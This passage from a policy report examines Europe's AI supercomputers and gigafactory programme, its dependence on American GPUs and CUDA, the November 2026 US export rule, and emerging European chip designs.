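| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 63 days |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 6 days |

These times assume that the machine does nothing else and never breaks down. If the developers needed 16-bit arithmetic instead of FP8, the times would double. IT4LIA would use 14 million GPU-hours on the run, nearly six times EuroHPC's largest award. At the market price assumed earlier, €2 to €3 per GPU-hour, that is worth €28 million to €42 million, which a European government could easily afford.

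But it wouldn't get a frontier laboratory for the money, because the final training run is only a small part of such a laboratory's computing. At the same utilisation, the two Amazon and Anthropic sites could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under two days. Anthropic needs much more hardware because it also runs experiments to find out which data and methods work, tests and retrains its models, and serves paying customers. A team in Bologna would have to make most of its choices without those experiments, and then find other computers to run the finished model.

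The team would also need training methods, and the leading companies don't publish many of theirs. With publicly known methods, it would probably train a weaker model than a leading company could with the same amount of computing. Finding better methods takes experiments, which also need a lot of computing.

IT4LIA could therefore train a respectable large model for Europe, perhaps once a year if its other users were willing to wait. By the time each model was finished, the leading companies would have released several newer ones.

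### The gigafactories

The EU is responding to the shortage of very large machines with a new programme of AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC opened a call for tenders for up to seven of them, which *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes as industry-led facilities for training, adapting and running advanced models. The call has two parts, or lots. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the funding and relative sizes, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum number of chips.

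| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Initial size, compared with Europe's most powerful AI factory | at least equal | up to twice as large |
| Final size on the same comparison | at least 3 times | at least 4 times |
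| Final size in chips | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |

Both final sizes imply that Europe's most powerful AI factory has about 25,000 chips, so it must be JUPITER. Seven gigafactories of the minimum size would have 600,000 chips. If all were Blackwell GPUs, they would provide 6,000 training exaflops, six times as much as Solstice, and would need about 1.2 gigawatts on the assumptions used for IT4LIA. That is about 60% of the 2 gigawatts that Europe 2031 projects for Europe at the end of 2026, but only 0.3% of the roughly 370 gigawatts it projects worldwide in 2031.

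#### How much of the money is certain

The usual figure for the programme is €30 billion, with €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, pointed out on the first day that only about €1 billion was committed, which is the sum of the first-phase payments in the table. The second phase adds €4 billion, which depends on the EU budget after 2027, and member states must at least match both amounts. Among the states that have named a figure, France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* ("EU launches call for projects to create up to 7 gigafactories"). The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts Portugal's offer at up to €200 million, for a site on the Atlantic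 coast.

The EU and its member states will promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, but the operator has to finance the building and the chips beforehand. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. An equal contribution from member states would bring the maximum public share to 34%.

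Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, thinks this is too little. He told reporters in November that the 30 to 35% originally envisaged applied only to the computing part of a gigafactory, so public purchases would fill at most 10 to 15% of the site. He also complained that operators had to keep 60% of the capacity available for the public sector, which could leave expensive chips unused. "Our investors can't finance that at the moment," he said in German. Telekom may bid, so Höttges has an interest in better terms, but his complaint is consistent with interface's warning that demand will decide whether the sites succeed.

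The tender rules allow large global companies, including American cloud providers, to rent much of a gigafactory in its early years. This would make the site easier to finance and raise Europe's share of world capacity. It would do less for European companies that need computing, at least until the operator signed up more of them as customers, which the rules require it to plan for.

#### Where the call stands

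EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all bids. It later moved the deadline for Lot 2, the larger sites, to 3 December, and announced on 5 November that it was extending the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the extension gives member states the time they need to complete their budget procedures and commit money. Bidders who had already submitted a tender or saved a draft had to enter it again.

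Bidding for Lot 2 closed on 3 December, and as of 5 December EuroHPC had not announced a winner in either lot. Telekom had said in November that it had not yet decided whether to invest. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start work within 18 months, which fits the mid-2028 target in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). That target now looks optimistic for Lot 1. If EuroHPC took three months to evaluate the February bids and sign contracts, the 18 months would run until November 2028, and the sites would need only a third of their final number of chips by then.

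## Whether the machines make Europe more sovereign

When EuroHPC JU announced the contract for IT4LIA, Gabriella Scipione of CINECA called the future machine a "secure, sovereign and high-performance environment". American companies supply its GPUs, network, servers and data platform. If technological sovereignty is the ability to obtain, run and control a technology without another power's permission, IT4LIA gives Italy only part of it. Italy will be able to run the machine without permission, at least for some years, but it needs American permission to obtain it, because the US government can block exports of the chips.

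### Layers of sovereignty

Kyosovska and Renda distinguish three kinds of sovereignty. Data sovereignty means that data stays subject to the rules of the place it came from, wherever it is stored. Operational sovereignty means that the customer can see and control what the provider does. Technological sovereignty means that the customer can keep operating even when disconnected from the supplier. Their example is a German project by OpenAI and the software company SAP. Delos Cloud would operate the system in Germany under government control, which would in principle provide data and operational sovereignty, but it was unclear whether the system would keep working without its technology supplier.

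For a supercomputer, it helps to divide these three kinds into six layers: where the data are stored, who owns and operates the machine, whose law applies, who makes the hardware, who controls the software, and how easily the buyer can replace a supplier.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Europe. A startup that rents GPUs from Amazon in Sweden therefore has its data in the EU, but its provider is under US jurisdiction. CINECA isn't an American provider, so the act doesn't apply to it directly. US export law, however, applies to the chip itself, so it can restrict what a European owner does with a GPU years after buying it.

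### Three machines compared

The table rates how much control Europe has at each layer of three machines. LUMI-AI is the Finnish machine that EuroHPC ordered in August.

| Layer | IT4LIA | Mimer | LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of data | High: Bologna | High: Linköping | High: Kajaani |
| Ownership and operation | High: publicly funded, CINECA operates it | High: EuroHPC owns it, NAISS operates it | High: publicly funded, CSC hosts it |
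| Law | Medium: EU data rules, but US export rules for the chips | Medium, for the same reason | Medium, for the same reason |
| Hardware | Low: Nvidia, Dell and VAST Data, with Italy's E4 as integrator | Low to medium: Nvidia chips, but Bull builds it with Nokia switches | Medium: AMD chips and IBM storage, but Bull builds it with a European network |
| Software for the GPUs | Low: CUDA and Nvidia AI Enterprise | Low: CUDA, under an open-source platform | Medium: AMD's open-source ROCm |
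| Replacing a supplier | Low | Low for the GPUs, medium for the rest | Medium |

All three machines rate well on the layers that users notice most, such as where their data are held and who decides on their applications. They differ in hardware and software, and none rates high on either.

Bull accounts for much of the difference in hardware. Bull (2026) announced on 31 March that the French state had bought all of the company from the Atos group, at a value of up to €404 million. The Brussels Times' *French Government completes buyout of Atos’ strategic operations* (2026) puts Bull's workforce at around 3,000 and its 2025 revenue at €720 million. LUMI-AI's contract alone is worth more than half of that revenue. The business includes supercomputers for nuclear deterrence, which helps explain why France wanted to own it. Datacentre Solutions' *French State completes acquisition of Bull* describes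 its factory in Angers as the only one of its kind in Europe.

A European builder helps most after the machine is delivered. Bull's engineers can repair racks, cooling and power supplies without American approval. Bull's BXI technology is also the basis of LUMI-AI's network, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Dell would have to obey a US order to stop servicing IT4LIA, though E4 might be able to take over some of the work. But Bull still has to buy its GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

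Unlike the other two, IT4LIA has a section for inference that uses accelerators from the Dutch company Axelera AI and CPUs from the French company SiPearl. EuroHPC didn't give the section's size. HammerHAI's equivalent is tiny, with nine Axelera chips beside 860 Nvidia GPUs, according to HLRS.

Axelera's current data-centre chip, Europa, performs 629 trillion operations per second on eight-bit whole numbers, according to Converge Digest's *Axelera Launches Europa AIPU with 629 TOPS*. A Blackwell GPU reaches about 5,000 trillion at eight bits without sparsity. If the nine chips are Europas, together they would be slightly faster than one Blackwell GPU and would supply 0.13% of HammerHAI's eight-bit speed. IT4LIA would need about 650 Europas to raise its eight-bit speed by 1%.

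These sections make more sense as test sites than as replacements. Daniele Cesarini of CINECA told Business Wire that the centre was ready to "host and validate" the Europa chips. A public supercomputing centre is a good first customer for a young chip company because it is demanding.

### The case for sovereignty through public machines

EuroHPC, CINECA and HLRS make much the same case for the machines, and Nvidia publishes it in their words. EuroHPC JU describes HammerHAI as able to handle work that usually goes to commercial AI clouds, free of charge, while operating in Germany under EU data security rules. HLRS calls it a "sovereign European alternative". In NVIDIA's June release, HLRS director Michael Resch spoke of "secure, national AI infrastructure". The argument has three premises:

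1. Without public machines, European startups and researchers would rent much of their computing from American cloud companies.
2. European public bodies own and operate the new machines and follow European law.
3. Users are sovereign if no foreign company can read their data, change their terms or shut them out, even if the chips are foreign.

The main objection to the premise about clouds is that a startup still has to rent commercial capacity once it has customers. But training is often the step that uses the most sensitive data, such as medical records, for which Mimer has special storage. The startup also owns the finished model, which is a file it can run on a European cloud or move between providers.

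The strongest argument that the machines make Europe more sovereign is that Europeans own and operate them, though the operators still depend on their suppliers' software. HammerHAI, for example, uses HPE's Morpheus program to manage its whole system. A host could test its independence by disconnecting its machine from all suppliers' servers for a month and recording what failed.

Most of the dispute is about whether it matters that the chips are foreign. Kyosovska and Renda illustrate the view that it doesn't with a marathon runner, who is no less a national champion for winning in foreign shoes. They call the metaphor "wildly oversimplified". It fits a finished supercomputer fairly well for its first few years, but not the next purchase, because a computing centre may have to rewrite programs to switch chip brands, while a runner can easily switch shoes. The centre also needs spare parts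 and software updates for the hardware it already has.

SAP makes a similar argument for its project with OpenAI. It says sovereignty means owning the rules, the operations and the data, and doesn't require reinventing every layer. That definition is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its data private, but too weak for a government that worries about losing access to the technology.

### The case that Europe is buying a new dependence

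Kyosovska and Renda accept that Europe needs computing power but think that it is acquiring most of it in a risky way. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nvidia supplies the overwhelming majority of the GPUs that Europe is installing.
2. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software are costly to move, so each purchase makes the next one from Nvidia more likely.
3. A buyer without good alternatives has to accept the supplier's terms, and those of the supplier's government.
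4. Europe could reduce this dependence by buying differently, without giving up competitive machines.

The premise about Nvidia's share has weakened slightly since the study came out in November 2025. Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI will both use AMD chips, which leaves Nvidia with about three quarters of the GPUs in the EU's AI factories. Having a second supplier gives Europe some protection against Nvidia's prices or a failure of its technology, but none against the US government, because AMD is American too.

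Kyosovska and Renda argue that the EU has "virtually no alternative" to foreign GPUs, which would weaken its bargaining power. Turning to China could provoke American retaliation, and US rules would make it harder to combine some Chinese and American chips in one cluster. They may underrate what Europe could withhold in return. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. But those machines are already in Taiwan, and cutting off service for them would eventually leave Europe short of chips too. Threatening to do so might deter an embargo, but it would do little to help Europe negotiate a discount.

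A stronger objection is that the dependence on Nvidia isn't new. A startup that rents from a commercial cloud usually uses Nvidia chips already. If it moves to a public machine such as HammerHAI, it still depends on Nvidia but no longer on the cloud company.

Kyosovska and Renda can reply that public purchases should do more than copy the market, because a government that spends hundreds of millions of euros on computers can ask for open software and a second supplier, which a startup can't. They still favor buying American while gradually building European, since they think an architecture "made in Europe" would unavoidably destroy competitiveness today. So both sides would have bought most of these machines, but they disagree about the conditions Europe should attach. How much those conditions matter depends on how strongly CUDA ties users to Nvidia.

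Harold expects Nvidia's position to spread further. Through CUDA-Q, Nvidia can sell the computing around a quantum machine whichever type of quantum hardware succeeds.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. It includes an extended version of the C++ language, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries for common tasks such as multiplying matrices or moving data between GPUs. Nvidia introduced it in 2007, years before its rivals had anything comparable, and many scientific and AI programs were first written for it. CUDA officially supports only Nvidia's chips. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is open source.

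The more directly a program uses CUDA, the harder it is to move off Nvidia chips. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that sends the work to CUDA on Nvidia chips and to ROCm on AMD chips. PyTorch's AMD version accepts "cuda" as the name of the device, so a simple training program may need no changes.

Programs with their own CUDA code need translating to run on AMD GPUs. AMD's programming interface, HIP, has nearly the same commands under different names, so a tool can replace most of the names automatically. For example, cudaMalloc, the command for reserving memory, becomes hipMalloc. The translated program may still give wrong results. Nvidia's GPUs process calculations in groups of 32, while the AMD chips in the existing LUMI supercomputer use groups of 64. A program that assumes 32 when it adds up a group's results could leave out half of them.

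The hardest programs to move are those that engineers have tuned by hand for one chip, or that depend on an Nvidia library without a full AMD equivalent. CUDA programs don't normally run on AMD chips until somebody has translated them, so Kyosovska and Renda overstate the case when they write that the GPUs of competitors such as AMD are compatible with CUDA.

Developers have trained language models on LUMI, which has almost 12,000 AMD GPUs. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model once on LUMI and once on Nvidia GPUs to check that its code worked on both. The two versions performed almost equally well. Silo AI, a Finnish company that AMD later bought, and the University of Turku trained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model, on 512 of LUMI's GPUs, using an adapted version of a training program from Nvidia and Microsoft.

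These projects show that large-scale training on AMD chips works, but they are weaker evidence of how much effort it would take an ordinary company. Both teams had specialists, and a startup that gave up halfway probably wouldn't have published that. The LUMI AI Factory has served small companies on the same hardware since April 2025, so some of them can evidently manage the difficulties.

By a rough calculation, users with small computing awards and programs that are hard to move are the most likely to be tied to Nvidia. If two programmers need three months to move a program to LUMI, at €8,000 each per month, the move costs €48,000. A full Fast Lane award on LUMI is worth €100,000 to €150,000 at the market price assumed earlier, so the move is worthwhile. A Playground award is worth only €10,000 to €15,000, so a startup would do better to wait for an Nvidia machine. If the program uses only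 PyTorch and needs two days of changes, even the Playground award justifies the work.

Switching is therefore easy for many AI users but hard for users of some scientific codes. Some of the work is needed only once, because a program that has run on both kinds of chip is easier to keep compatible with both.

### What American export rules already allow

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November extended these controls to what data centres do with the chips.

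The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies worldwide, including in Europe.

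"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A Blackwell GPU scores 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 at FP8. At FP4 it is twice as fast but uses half as many bits, so the score is the same. The threshold is therefore equal to 300 Blackwell GPUs, or three quarters of Mimer.

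Few users of EuroHPC machines will come near the limit. The largest award averages about 270 GPUs over a full year, which is just below it, but a company that used up the award in six months would need about 550 and exceed it. The limit would also matter only if the applicant belonged to a Chinese group, as some European companies do. Volvo Cars, for example, is Swedish, but its majority owner, Geely, is Chinese. The limit is more likely to affect commercial data centres, because they rent out larger clusters for longer.

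Two details of the rule matter more for sovereignty than its threshold. First, the rule also covers a change of use after the chips are exported, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provided significant computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Second, the rule sets no minimum American share, so a European server with a few controlled American chips is covered like an American one.

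The rule doesn't stop Europeans from buying chips for their own use. BIS restored licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would be diverted. None of these five is in Europe, but not all of them are adversaries of the United States. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, before the public comment period.

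The United States has planned to limit AI chip exports to most EU countries before. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. It gave ten EU countries nearly free access and set limits for the other 17, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and Luxembourg. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it.

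### If Washington stopped supplies

If the US government went much further and banned the supply of new chips, spare parts and software updates to Europe, some effects would come much sooner than others.

| What the US halts | At once | Over the following years |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Machines without their GPUs stay unfinished | Europe's share of world computing shrinks |
| Spare parts | Little, while local stocks last | Machines gradually lose GPUs |
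| Software updates | Little, on installed versions | Security gaps accumulate, and new AI tools stop working |

A ban on new chips would do the earliest damage. IT4LIA, HammerHAI and Mimer would lose any GPUs that Nvidia hadn't yet delivered. The ban would also keep new chips from LUMI-AI, Alice Recoque, the AI factories that had yet to order their computers, and the gigafactories, whose chips, as Stan notes, will still come from America.

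Machines already in service would keep running. If 5% of GPUs failed for good each year and nobody could replace them, IT4LIA would still have about 7,000 of its 8,200 after three years and 6,300 after five. Technicians could repair servers with parts from broken ones. A failed network switch would be more serious because it can disconnect many servers at once, and IT4LIA's network comes from Nvidia. LUMI-AI would be better protected against this problem.

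Installed software doesn't stop working when updates end. Nvidia has said that its GPUs contain no kill switch, although outsiders can't fully verify this because much of the low-level software is secret. Nvidia AI Enterprise is more vulnerable because it is sold as a subscription, but centres can replace much of it with open-source programs. Security is the bigger problem, because these machines serve many companies at once and use software to keep their data separate, so an unrepaired flaw could expose one company's data to another. A centre might have to restrict access within months of the discovery of a serious flaw. Europeans could repair the open parts of ROCm themselves, but not CUDA.

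Europe would lose the most if its capacity didn't grow. If world capacity kept growing 2.2-fold a year, Europe's share would fall from 5% to about 0.5% in three years. Its scientists would still have working machines, but its AI companies would be far behind.

A startup on an American cloud would be worse off if the ban also covered services, because the provider could end its access the same day. Public ownership turns that possible overnight loss into a decline over several years. This substantial gain in sovereignty is the best argument for the machines on this question, although Europe would still need a replacement for them.

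A complete ban is unlikely, because Nvidia and AMD would lose a large market and BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology. A threat is more plausible, and could work without any ban. Kyosovska and Renda recall that, in its 2025 trade deal, the EU renewed its commitment to buy American products under the threat that the United States would withdraw its support for Ukraine's defence. Europe would be in a weaker position in such a negotiation while it is waiting for tens of thousands of GPUs than after they are installed.

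### European chips

Europe's most advanced effort is the one behind IT4LIA's small European section. On 3 December 2026, SiPearl and Axelera announced a joint inference server and expected to deliver the first servers within days. GeekRadar's *SiPearl and Axelera pair European chip designs in an AI inference server* (2026) reports that wider sales will follow in 2027 and the companies gave no price. SiPearl's Rhea1, an 80-core CPU, runs the operating system and prepares the data, and Axelera's Europa runs the AI model. According to Telecompaper's *SiPearl and Axelera to launch sovereign AI server*, the companies promise customers full ownership of the servers.

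*Europe builds its own AI server* (Peddie, 2026) uses the phrase "sovereign silicon", which fits the chip's design better than its production. SiPearl's Rhea1 uses cores designed by Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner, and TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. An interruption of Taiwanese production would stop SiPearl's deliveries as well as Nvidia's.

Even a European design may fall under US rules. The US claims jurisdiction over certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept this claim worldwide in scope. The usual threshold for an advanced AI chip is a total processing performance of 4,800, and Europa's is 5,032 (629 × 8). If Europa's manufacturer uses American equipment or software, as practically every maker of advanced chips does, BIS could probably treat it as a controlled chip.

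Europa is also much weaker than Nvidia's GPUs at serving language models, mainly because its memory is slower. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each occupies 8 gigabytes. Europa reads 200 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 25 tokens per second for a single user. A Blackwell GPU reads 8,000 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 1,000. Serving several users together increases both chips' total output, but the forty-fold difference in memory speed remains. A chip like Europa can still be good value for small models and for analysing video, where a GPU would be oversized.

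SiPearl's history shows how long such projects take. *SiPearl's long-awaited Rhea CPU finally gets in the lab* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that the company planned to make the chip available at the end of the year. The first processors for JUPITER went to Bull in September, "with a lot of delay" (Rißka, *Deutscher Supercomputer*, translated from German). By then, JUPITER's GPU section had long been in service. *Épül a Jupiter, Európa első exascale gépe* ("Jupiter, Europe's first exascale machine, is under construction"; HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) gives the final composition of the CPU section: 162 servers with two Rhea1 chips each and 582 with two AMD processors each. Europe's flagship will therefore contain 324 SiPearl chips, 1,164 AMD processors and about 23,500 Nvidia GPUs.

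The next generation, Rhea2, is due to go into Alice Recoque, again beside American GPUs. SiPearl also needs companies to build servers around its chips. *SiPearl turns to Taiwan ODMs to bring Rhea-based servers to market* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes the company's efforts to win over Taiwanese manufacturers.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. SiPearl and the chip designer Semidynamics are developing a full rack for inference whose CPU and accelerator would both come from Europe, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Semidynamics and SiPearl to develop EU sovereign rack scale AI compute platform*. SiPearl's *Press corner* also lists the company as an associate member of AION, a French consortium formed to bid for a gigafactory.

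EuroHPC's own chip programme, DARE, is starting with three designs: a general-purpose processor, an accelerator for high-precision scientific work and another for AI inference. BeBeez reports that all three will use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Anyone can design a RISC-V chip without paying for a licence. Using it would remove the dependence on Arm but not on TSMC. Axelera is developing the inference chip with a grant of up to €61.6 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Axelera AI Secures up to €61.6 Million Grant*. The maximum grant is about a fifth of the price of IT4LIA.

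None of these projects is building a substitute for the GPUs that train large models. If they all succeed, Europe could have its own designs for CPUs, inference chips and chips for some scientific work around 2030, but it would still import its training chips.

### Do EU rules favour European suppliers?

EU policy supports European chips mainly with subsidies. The Chips Act, in force since 2023, finances factories and research but doesn't oblige anyone to buy what they produce. EuroHPC pays for DARE and has included European accelerators in two of its AI factory computers. It mentions "sovereign cloud capabilities" in Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI, but that machine has the same American suppliers as IT4LIA and no announced section with European chips.

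No binding preference keeps American GPUs out, and a strict rule in favour of European ones would have left EuroHPC with no GPUs to buy. By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC had signed six contracts for AI factory computers, all for machines with American GPUs. Bull won two of the contracts, which kept part of the money in Europe, but HPE and Dell also won large shares of the work.

Kyosovska and Renda propose conditions instead of a ban. They want the EU to buy GPUs from several suppliers and to require Nvidia to open CUDA and its AI Enterprise software to competitors on neutral terms. Publicly funded centres would have to use open-source management software and portable programs. They also suggest closer ties with South Korea and Japan, which dominate the supply of the memory chips that every GPU needs.

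The demand about CUDA is the least realistic, given their own account of Europe's weak bargaining position. Nvidia has little reason to give up its main advantage for a customer that can't go elsewhere. Portability is easier because the buyer can insist on it without Nvidia's consent. EuroHPC could, for example, fund the translation of widely used scientific programs and ask its centres to test them regularly on both Nvidia and AMD chips. The programs that run on Mimer's GPUs will still need CUDA. The Mimer platform that NAISS director Erik Lindahl praised for its "strong commitment to open source", in Bull's press release on the contract, manages users and jobs.
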